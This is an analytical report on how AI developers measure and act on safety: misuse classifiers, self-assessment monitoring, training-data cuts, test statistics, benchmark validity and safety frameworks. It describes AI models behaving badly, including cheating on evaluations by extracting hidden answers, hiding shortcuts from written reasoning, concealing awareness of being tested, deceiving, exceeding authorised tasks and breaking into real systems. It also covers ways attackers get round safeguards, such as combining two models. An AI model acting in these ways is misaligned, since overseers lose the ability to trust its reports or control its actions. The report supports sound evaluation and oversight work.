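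A later red team had less success. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post on Anthropic's published results, reports that Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours and 6,500 requests trying to get a working cyberattack tool out of Claude Fable 5.1 alone, and failed. It got four when it also used a second, weaker model, so a safeguard on one model can't fully control what people do with several.

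### A model that checks its own conversations

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) described a cheaper tool that Anthropic had been using since June. After each answer, a short extra instruction prompts Claude to assess the conversation and report whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, whether Claude refused, and why. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

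These percentages measure agreement with another AI, not confirmed harm. If the stronger classifier missed a fifth of all harmful conversations and Claude missed the same ones, Claude would catch 62% of the total.

Even a 1% false-positive rate creates a lot of work for reviewers when misuse is rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful. Out of a million conversations, Claude would correctly flag 780 and wrongly flag 9,990, so only about 7% of its flags would be right. Reviewers could not reasonably ban someone over a single flag, and would need the urgency scores and repeated flags to find the serious cases.

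The tool needs little extra computation because the conversation is still in the computer's memory when Claude assesses it. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, puts the extra computation at under 2%, compared with nearly a quarter for some separate safety models. It also reports that when Anthropic tried the tool as a live filter, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. With a live filter, attackers can see at once which message was blocked and keep rewording it until a version gets through.

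Anthropic therefore runs the tool in the background, groups the flags by organisation every night, and sends accounts with many serious flags to its safety team. This process found one business customer responsible for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US authorities' clearing house for such cases. The discovery was valuable, but the number suggests that many violations can occur before anyone acts on the flags.

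O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that a model an attacker has just fooled is a poor judge of the same conversation. A separate classifier may be less intelligent, but the attacker has not been talking to it. This is a good reason to keep other safeguards alongside self-assessment, because two filters with a shared weakness add little to each other. Self-assessment is still worth keeping, since it has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed. Zhang and colleagues present it as one additional layer.

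### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Neither approach helps once a developer publishes a model's weights, because users can then run it without any filter or monitor. The Chinese company Moonshot tried to limit the capability itself by removing material related to cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. It also trained a version with that material left in, which allows a rare comparison of the same model with and without this kind of mitigation. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results on Moonshot's own test of how well a model can exploit real software flaws.

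| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points, which looks large or small depending on the comparison. They doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. The released model can still do most of what the uncut one could.

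How much harm the cuts prevent depends on which tasks the model can no longer do. If it lost the hardest ones, which an attack on a well-defended company would require, the cuts could prevent more harm than the scores suggest. If it lost a random tenth of the tasks, attackers could probably find another flaw that the model can still exploit.

The result also depends on what attackers would otherwise use. They could already download DeepSeek's model, which scored higher on this test than the released Kimi. Moonshot said it aimed to avoid advancing what freely available models can do, and on this test it succeeded, since the uncut version would have raised the best open score by 4.8 points. It is much harder to argue that the cuts made anyone safer than before the release.

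The scores do not cover attackers who train the model further on the missing material. Moonshot can't withdraw the model if such training turns out to be easy, so a developer in its position has a stronger reason to test for this before release than one that can still change its filters.

### What safeguards cost

Safeguards use computing power and hinder legitimate users. Updating Anthropic's 2025 classifiers to recognise newly discovered attacks reduced the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%, but it also raised the share of harmless questions they blocked in one set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. A biologist would notice this far more than the average customer, who rarely asks such questions.

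The rate across all users can therefore look small. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that that model's safeguards stepped in during under 5% of sessions on average. This includes justified interventions, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions with mistaken ones. By Anthropic's count, the next version's cyber safeguards made 60% fewer mistakes, and its biology safeguards stepped in 85% less often on harmless questions.

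Anthropic releases one model at two levels of protection, so part of the effect of safeguards on legitimate tasks can be measured directly. The *System Card* (2026) for the September versions explains that Fable 5.1, for general use, and Mythos 5.1, for vetted users, are the same model, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of 66 difficult computing tasks, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. paddo points out that none of the tasks is about cybersecurity. Fable's cyber safeguards had mistaken some of them for attacks and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which did worse.

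Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the 5.1-point gap would not be conclusive on its own. But Anthropic attributes the gap to the tasks on which the safeguards intervened. Anthropic also ran this test with an earlier, less precise version of the safeguards, so customers may see a smaller drop.

Passing suspicious requests to an older model also created a weakness. In one set of tests, attackers tried to make the AI act against its user's wishes. The safeguards sent 64% of requests to the older model, and every successful attack came through one of its answers. None of Fable's own 2,826 answers led to a successful attack. Anthropic found the weakness by testing the whole product as customers receive it. Tests of Fable alone would have missed it, and in tests of the classifier alone, every diverted request might have been counted as a success.

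To decide how strict a safeguard should be, a developer has to weigh these costs against the harm prevented. Suppose the safeguard in the invented case uses $4m of computing power a year and wrongly refuses two million requests, each worth $2 to the user. It prevents $16m of harm at a total cost of $8m. A looser setting would prevent $12m of harm and wrongly refuse only half a million requests, for a total cost of $5m. The looser setting prevents more harm per dollar ($2.40 against $2.00), but the stricter one is still worth having if nothing better is available, because the extra $3m prevents a further $4m of harm. If another mitigation could prevent more than $1.33 of harm per dollar, the developer should choose the looser setting and spend the $3m on that mitigation, to the extent that savings to users can be turned into money for safety work.

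## How far can the measurements be trusted?

Test results can misdirect safety work even when they are calculated correctly. A test may be too small to reveal a rare failure or may measure something other than safety, and a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), calling a model safer than its predecessor means only that it scored better on a set of tests that people designed.

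### Rare failures

Suppose a safeguard passes all of 10,000 tests. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean record is given by

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. A service that handles 100 million requests a day could still have up to 30,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, but these tests can't show that. To lower the bound to 100 failures a day, the developer would need three million tests without a failure.

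The bound is too low if the tests resemble each other. Anthropic tested its 2025 classifiers on 10,000 disguised versions of only 25 harmful questions. If the classifiers had blocked every version, and whether a version got through depended only on the question, the 10,000 versions would have amounted to 25 independent tests, and the upper bound would have been about 11%.

Graders that miss failures cause a similar error. If a grader catches 80% of failures, the upper bound rises to 3/(0.8 × n), or 37,500 failures a day. When AISI measured how often models cheat in its tests, it sensibly checked its automated monitor against examples that people had found by hand, to estimate how many cases the monitor misses. It treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

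The risk is much higher when people deliberately search for failures. The figure of 30,000 assumes that real requests are like the test requests, but an attacker keeps trying until something works. If 0.03% of attempts succeed, someone who makes 10,000 automated attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success, and can then reuse the trick or publish it. That trick may work nearly every time, even though the failure rate across ordinary requests has hardly changed. A skilled attacker will need fewer attempts, because they can use each refusal as a hint about what to try next. According to the UK government, AISI's first report on AI trends found that every system AISI had tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass. However, the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models.

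Running more tests works well for accidental failures, such as the chatbot's wrong doses. For deliberate misuse, a developer learns more from how many hours a capable red team needs to succeed. But a better attacker may need only five hours where the red team needed 50. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, cautions that red teaming depends on the testers' expertise and creativity, which may not match an attacker's, and that nobody can try every possible input.

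Small samples also make it hard to compare safeguards. If one filter blocks 97% of 500 harmful prompts and another blocks 98% of a different 500, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to +3 percentage points, so the developer has little reason to prefer either. Testing both filters on the same prompts usually narrows the interval without adding tests. Only 16% of 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to a review by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), *Measuring what Matters*, as reported in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety testing.

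### Choices about scoring and set-up

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended mostly on how METR treated the cheating attempts (eWeek, 2026).

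| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

None of these rules is clearly right, because a model that steals an answer might or might not have been able to work it out itself. METR does not regard any of the numbers as robust. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, but based this on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

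The software around a model can matter just as much. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI's Astra scored 62.7% on a reasoning test in the standard set-up and 99.9% in OpenAI's own, which preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. The comparison that spread set Astra's 99.9% against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different set-up. Anyone forecasting the next model's abilities from those two figures would badly overestimate how much the model itself had improved.

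Even published figures may change. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of Astra and found that the hallucination rate listed for the model dropped from 4.2% to 2% on the day of release, then returned to 4.2%. The rate listed for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Astra had the lower rate in both versions, but the temporary figures put GPT-5.6 Sol's rate at nearly five times Astra's, rather than about three times.

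Developers can prevent most of these errors fairly easily by setting the scoring rules before the test, running every candidate in the same set-up, and publishing the result under each reasonable choice. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI replaced single scores with curves that show how performance changes with the amount of reasoning. Cheating is harder to deal with, because publishing three estimates doesn't settle which one to use in a risk model.

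### Does a safety score measure safety?

A test can give the same score every time and still measure the wrong thing. *EvalSafetyGap* separates several kinds of evidence that a test is valid. For the medical chatbot, the questions should cover the drugs people ask about (*content validity*). Scores should agree with those from other tests of dosing errors (*convergent validity*), and agree less with scores on a general medical exam (*discriminant validity*). They should also predict how many patients come to harm (*predictive validity*), which is what the developer wants to know.

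Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether safety benchmarks differed much from tests of general ability. They applied principal component analysis to 26 chat models' scores on a dozen standard capability tests to find the direction in which the scores varied most. Each model's position along that direction, which accounted for about 71% of the variation, became its capability score. They then checked how closely safety scores followed capability scores.

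MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two popular tests of how well a model satisfies human preferences, had correlations of 0.79 and 0.62 with capability. Capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so these two "alignment" tests were hard to tell apart from capability tests. Scores like these make it easy to present an improvement in capability as progress in safety, a practice known as *safetywashing*.

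A safety improvement that comes from greater capability can still be real. For example, patients benefit if a more capable chatbot gives fewer wrong doses. But the correlation between capability and safety scores makes it harder for a developer to decide which safety methods to pay for. If a model trained with a new $2m method scores 82 on a safety test, against 70 for its predecessor, but models of its general ability usually score 80, then the method added only about two points. The developer would have gained the other ten without it. Developers can measure a method's own effect by comparing the same model with and without it, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

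Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran a broader check in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, using 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or gave unreliable rankings. Two benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank the models in roughly the same order. Benchmarks for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content often did not, and many of the correlations between them were close to zero or negative. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with each other.

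BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, shows how this can happen. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ is often the only bias result reported in recent commercial releases, so a company could improve its model's reasoning and report the higher score as a reduction in bias.

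The grading method also had a large effect. Benchmarks that used an AI judge tended to agree with each other even when they were supposed to measure different things. Both using an AI judge was a better predictor of agreement between two benchmarks than covering the same subject. If a developer switches from multiple-choice questions to an AI judge, its models may therefore change rank for reasons that have little to do with safety.

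Safety may have several parts that don't improve together, so Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. For example, models that did better at refusing harmful requests did worse at answering harmless ones, and an average of the two scores would hide that trade-off. The benchmarks consist of single questions and answers, so the results may not hold for tests of agents.

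Researchers can now check a new safety test fairly easily, because Desai and colleagues published their models' answers and scores. The check would detect a test with the same flaw as the BBQ benchmark. It can't establish that a test predicts harm, because it compares benchmarks only with other benchmarks, few of which have been validated. To establish that, a developer needs records of what happened to the people who used the system.

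### Tests that models recognise

An *alignment evaluation* tests whether a model pursues the goals that its developers and users intend. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such an evaluation. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves in real use, and the developer may spend too little on correcting its misalignment.

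The size of the error depends on how often the model recognises a test and on how much its behaviour then changes. If a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary tasks but only 0.1% of the tests it recognises, and it recognises 80% of them, the measured rate is

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 1% = 0.28%,

which is less than a third of the true rate. Testers could correct for this if they knew which tests the model had recognised, but models often don't mention it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, from a think tank on AI policy, gives AISI's results for Claude Opus 4.6. It identified tests correctly 80% of the time and disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%, so recognition had gone up while disclosure had gone down.

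Researchers can also look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes (simple classifiers) on the internal activity of Llama 3.3, an older open model. The probes could separate test prompts from real ones, which suggests that the model represented the difference internally but doesn't show that it acted on it.

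OpenAI has studied whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared agents' decisions in tests with similar decisions in real use, focusing on long tasks in which the agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests, whereas people usually fear that models will do better in tests than in real use.

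Their explanation is that models guess what a test is for, and often guess wrong. An agent that thinks the test is about persistence, for instance, might push past a warning that it would respect in ordinary work. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective. In an experiment, telling the agent it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong one lowered it. SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, a consultant's commentary on the work, puts the swing for GPT-6.1 Sol at 74 points.

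The experiment is good evidence that a model's idea of the objective affects its score, but weaker evidence that awareness of being tested is harmless. A model that already suspects it is being tested learns little from being told, so its behaviour might not change even if the suspicion had been affecting it. Some of the difference between tests and real use may also come from the situations, which are similar but not identical.

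These results mean that a developer can't apply a standard correction to its measurements, because a model can look safer than it is if it hides bad behaviour during tests, or more dangerous than it is if it misreads the objective. In the second case, the developer might spend money fixing a fault that users would rarely encounter.

The main remedy is to make tests more like real work. AISI built a tool that simulates a coding agent deployed inside an AI company, so that fewer details reveal that it is a test. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and real use directly, which is probably the better approach for behaviour that occurs often enough to be counted. Neither approach helps much with behaviour that a model would show only once, in a rare, high-stakes situation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company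 believes.

### When a measure becomes a target

*Goodhart's law* holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published in October 2026, describes a clear case. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check whether a model is taking shortcuts to get a good mark without doing the task properly. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning.

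Shortcuts that the model mentioned in its written reasoning fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had partly trained the model to stop mentioning its shortcuts. Anyone who relied on the written reasoning would have greatly overestimated the improvement, and might have moved staff to another problem just as this one became harder to detect.

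Google cited the case as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. This preserves useful but incomplete evidence, since the reasoning omitted 11.2% of the model's shortcuts even without the penalty. Testers also need to check what the model did, for example by comparing its code with the instructions.

Goodhart's law can also apply when nobody trains a model on a test. The blogger nostalgebraist raised this problem with Anthropic's Claude 4 models. Anthropic had run the same tests on many snapshots of a model during training and used the results to guide the training. nostalgebraist suspected an unstated rule, which was to continue until enough tests passed and then release that snapshot. Such a procedure guarantees a good result whether or not the model is safe. If each of 20 unsafe snapshots had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least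 one passed would be

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

Snapshots of one model resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

A developer that chooses the mitigation with the best test score will also tend to overestimate how well it works. If ten filters each block exactly 90% of attacks, and the developer tests each on its own random set of 200 attacks, the best score will average about 93% purely by luck. The developer will then expect about three percentage points more protection than it gets. Testing the chosen filter again on fresh attacks removes this error.

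Developers have to keep the fresh tests out of both training and model selection. Once a developer changes the model because it failed a reserved test, the developer is optimising for that test too, and so needs a steady supply of new ones. Supplying them costs money, but developers know how to do it. Preventing a model from learning to satisfy its graders in general is harder, because this behaviour may carry over to tests the model has never seen.

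### Undocumented assumptions

Every evaluation depends on assumptions, for example that the classifier used in the test is also switched on in the product. Anthropic's contractor chats showed that even this assumption can fail. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that a failed assumption can invalidate a whole safety assessment, and that developers often don't write their assumptions down. They also criticise selective testing, in which a company examines well-known hazards and never looks for others. Their remedy is a workbook in which assessors work through a model's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting, and record the evidence and reasoning behind each estimate.

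The essay *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* gives examples from 2025. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds of concern for biological weapons. It published many results, but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which tests had led to that conclusion. Google DeepMind shared results from six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human scores or saying what result would have changed its conclusion. Both companies may have been right about their models, but outsiders could not check their reasoning.

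Kasirzadeh made a more general criticism in 2024, when companies had only recently begun to publish safety frameworks. Nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly, so a company infers it from things that it can observe, such as test scores and the results of red-teaming, and then assigns the model a safety level. She treated this as a measurement like any other and asked whether it was valid and consistent. Besides the limits of red-teaming, she found five problems in the first version of Anthropic's policy:

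- It considered each model separately, although several models together might cause a catastrophe that none could cause alone.
- It counted only damage that AI caused "directly", which left out contributions such as an arms race.
- It left the highest safety levels undefined.
- It did not justify its numbers for a catastrophe, which were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
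- It lacked a way to hold the company responsible for placing a model in too low a level.

Her point about combinations has held up, as Trajectory Labs' two-model attack on Claude Fable 5.1 showed. Documentation has improved since 2024. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic lists limitations and breaks its argument about misaligned models into numbered claims, including one that its threat modelling is sufficient, so a critic can now say which claim is wrong. But writing the claims down doesn't make them more likely to be true, and even a thorough record will omit a hazard that nobody thought of.

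### What better practice can fix

Anthropic's recommendations cover designing, running and reporting evaluations, and most of the remedies described so far concern running them. Good design starts with the question a safety evaluation should answer, which Anthropic says is whether the model did the right thing with a particular input. The inputs should include both deliberately harmful requests and innocent ones that carry a high risk of accidental harm, such as a question about a drug dose.

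Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for researchers applying for its grants, asks them to state precisely what a test measures, what counts as a pass and why it matters. It also asks them to count needless refusals as failures. A medical chatbot that refused every question about doses would get a perfect score on a test that counted only dangerous answers, even though some users would then guess the dose.

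The most useful advice for reporting comes from *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026), an essay published with CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Batalis, who trained as a biochemist, wants people to read safety evaluations as they would read laboratory experiments, by asking what the researchers measured and what claims the result supports. A model that can pick the capital of Laos from four options may not be able to name it without them. Similarly, a model that can find errors which testers have added to a published laboratory protocol may not be able to help someone whose own experiment has failed. The error-finding result is valid, but a claim that the model can help with failed experiments needs a separate test.

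These practices reduce some errors much more than others. Larger samples and fixed scoring rules work well against chance and inconsistent set-ups. Clear definitions and several kinds of test make developers less likely to mistake capability for safety, although only real outcomes can confirm that a score predicts harm. Evaluation awareness and Goodhart's law are the most worrying sources of error, because more capable models are likely to be better at recognising tests, and developers are tempted to train models to score well on any useful test.

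Errors that favour one safeguard over another are the most likely to change a developer's priorities. A developer that overestimates every safeguard by five points will be too confident but will usually still pick the right one. If one safeguard looks ten points better than it is because its designers tuned it on the test, the developer may pick the wrong one. Before a close decision, the developer should retest the leading candidates on new material that none of their designers have seen, and compare the results with data from real use where the harm happens often enough to measure.

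## Do measurements change what AI companies release and spend?

Test results have changed several releases. In 2026, Anthropic restricted one model to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking, and OpenAI shelved a model that did badly in alignment tests. There is much less public evidence that measurements change how companies divide their safety budgets. Companies also write, interpret and revise their own rules for acting on results, so it matters who can check how they do this.

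### From a test result to an action

Leading developers publish these rules in *safety frameworks*, policies for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Each developer tests a model, compares the results with a threshold, adds the safeguards planned for that threshold, and decides whether they are good enough to go ahead. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. For models above this threshold, Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, access controls, rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses, and security against model theft.

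The table compares this policy with the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company measures | Help with chemical and biological weapons, misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research | Help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment |
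| What a crossed threshold triggers | A set of planned mitigations for that threshold | Safeguards before release at the "High" level, and during development too at "Critical" | A response plan, and a review of the safety case before release |
| Who judges the mitigations, and how | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and the benefits justify the risk | Company leaders decide, on the advice of an internal safety group, whether safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | An internal governance body decides whether the safety case is adequate |

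None of the three companies gives a number for how much risk is allowed to remain, or for how sure it must be that a safeguard works. The protected model in the earlier hypothetical example still added $4m of expected harm a year, so it could pass or fail under any of these frameworks.

Anthropic recommends that all AI developers make a "strong argument" that their models won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. It expects to meet this demanding standard for some thresholds but doesn't guarantee that it will for any. Anthropic says it no longer lists exact controls for future models because such lists proved too rigid. That is reasonable when attacks and defences change every few months, but it means an outsider can't predict how Anthropic will respond to a given test result.

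### Twelve frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could improve their scores substantially without new science.

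The criteria ask a company to state the maximum risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity, and to set its thresholds with a safety margin in case dangerous capabilities appear unexpectedly. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Companies also avoided firm commitments on the largest decisions, saying for example that they "may consider" pausing development, and several measured their risk relative to competitors. If every company does that, standards can fall across the industry without any company breaking a rule.

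Stelling and her co-authors all worked at SaferAI, which helped develop the criteria and has long argued for numerical limits, so companies that prefer verbal thresholds were bound to score badly. The scores cover written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. Even so, Stelling and her colleagues argue convincingly that these policies work better as tools for a company's own staff than as a way for outsiders to hold the company to account.

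### Releases that followed a measurement

The clearest documented case of measurement affecting a release is Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld it from general release, citing a leap in its ability to hack, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. AISI's test on a simulated company network supported this assessment. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear.

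However, the framework does not explain the decision. Anthropic's policy has thresholds for weapons, misalignment and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Mowshowitz finds it odd to leave cyber risks out of the core threats. To its credit, Anthropic acted on a danger that its main safety policy didn't require it to act on. But if it had released the model, nobody could have used the policy to object.

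Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Its safeguards passed some risky requests to a weaker model. The order of events suggests that the results for Mythos Preview led to these safeguards. Anthropic's figure for how often the safeguards were triggered measures the burden on users, not the reduction in risk. Anthropic judged that the safeguards reduced the risk enough for a general release, but the link between that judgement and any particular test result has to be inferred.

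In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to a Reuters report on the 28th. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Here too, an executive's statement links the decision to test results, but outsiders would need the scores and the pass mark to tell how far short the model fell or whether a slightly better one would have been released. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay was about a month. A year's delay would be stronger evidence that test results outweigh commercial plans.

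A fourth case is more ambiguous. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was using a model internally that it did not intend to release. According to Mowshowitz, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of whether it could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. He suggests that Anthropic may have specialised the model for internal work, thought it too dangerous to release, or thought it too useful to rivals. Only the explanation that it was too dangerous would be a case of measured risk changing a release.

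In the same risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" because its models had recently broken into real systems. Axios noted that the company was not slowing development broadly. The new rating may have changed priorities inside Anthropic, which did tighten its test environments after the incidents. But neither rating comes with a number or a required response, so the change in rating alone did not commit Anthropic to any action.

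### Thresholds that moved

A threshold is most useful when a company sets it before it knows the result. Anthropic has changed its rules repeatedly as its models have improved, and it deserves credit for recording the changes and its reasons. The most relevant ones are these:

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Dropped a fixed sixfold buffer in its tests | The science was too immature to set an exact buffer |
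| October 2024 | Made autonomous replication a prompt for more tests, no longer a trigger for stricter safeguards | The abilities it had in mind would not need those safeguards |
| May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from a security standard | Few employees could steal a model, so they hardly affect the risk |
| February 2026 | Stopped promising to hold back whatever its rivals do | A company that paused alone could leave the least careful developers to set the pace |
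| May 2026 | Rewrote the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | To follow the threat of concern more closely |
| July 2026 | Rewrote the threshold for automated AI research | The old wording might have counted cases where progress was not speeding up |

The last two are the threshold changes that Anthropic lists in its August report. All six changes loosened or narrowed a rule, or at least could have. Avoiding expensive safeguards for an ability that turns out to be harmless is a sensible reason for a change. Immature science is a less convincing reason to drop a buffer, because a company that is less sure of its measurements needs a wider buffer.

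The most important change came in February, when Anthropic narrowed its commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre on AI governance, explains that under the original policy Anthropic would have had to pause if it could not implement adequate mitigations in time. Anthropic now promises to delay only in certain circumstances. One is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Another is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model has strong safety measures, and its own are worse. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether these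 conditions hold.

Anthropic's argument about rivals is coherent, because the world may be no safer if one careful company stops and the others continue. But the argument makes measurement less decisive, because the same test result now leads to different actions depending on what other companies seem to be doing. Every company can also make this argument at the same time. Anthropic added in April that it might pause in other cases too, which leaves the choice with its executives.

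The July change came at an awkward moment. Anthropic counts the research threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If computing power and better algorithms normally make training nine times more effective in a year, the doubled rate is

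9 × 9 = 81 times a year.

Anthropic had already reworded this threshold in April. In July, it clarified that steady progress doesn't meet the threshold, even if progress would slow without AI tools. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to identify the start of runaway self-improvement, which steady progress gives less reason to expect.

The risk report covered the company's models as of 15 July, a week after the change took effect. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic changed the wording to avoid crossing it. Mowshowitz, who wants a much higher bar for changing rules, thinks the new wording on research is harder to follow but fine. He worries more about the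 weapons threshold, which now covers only models that can stand in for scarce human experts, not other routes to a new weapon.

METR's later study shows how little a threshold settles when the measurement is uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports its main estimate, that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold is at 2. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in the study. She also quotes Anthropic's own position, from the document it filed for its planned share sale, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Both readings fit the data, and Anthropic has no rule for deciding between them. With a safety buffer of the kind that Caputo and colleagues recommend,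 there would be less to argue about. Since the true rate could be 1.5 times the estimate, any estimate above

2 / 1.5 = 1.33

would count as a crossing.

Cotra also explains why a threshold like this one gives a late warning. Research depends on computing power for experiments as well as on people's work. If the two matter equally, progress in algorithms is proportional to

√(labour × computing power),

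so doubling it through labour alone takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times. She estimates that such progress must run two to three times faster for overall capabilities to advance twice as fast. Anthropic's researchers would therefore already be working at four to nine times their old speed when the company crossed the threshold. A developer that wants time to prepare should watch the researchers' speed as well as the overall rate of progress.

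Crossing the threshold would have limited consequences. Anthropic would have to get an outside review of any risk report with significant redactions, but it would have to stop only if one of its conditions about rivals held. It also plans stronger security, fuller logging of its AI development and better red teams for models at this level.

### Commercial pressure and the employees' view

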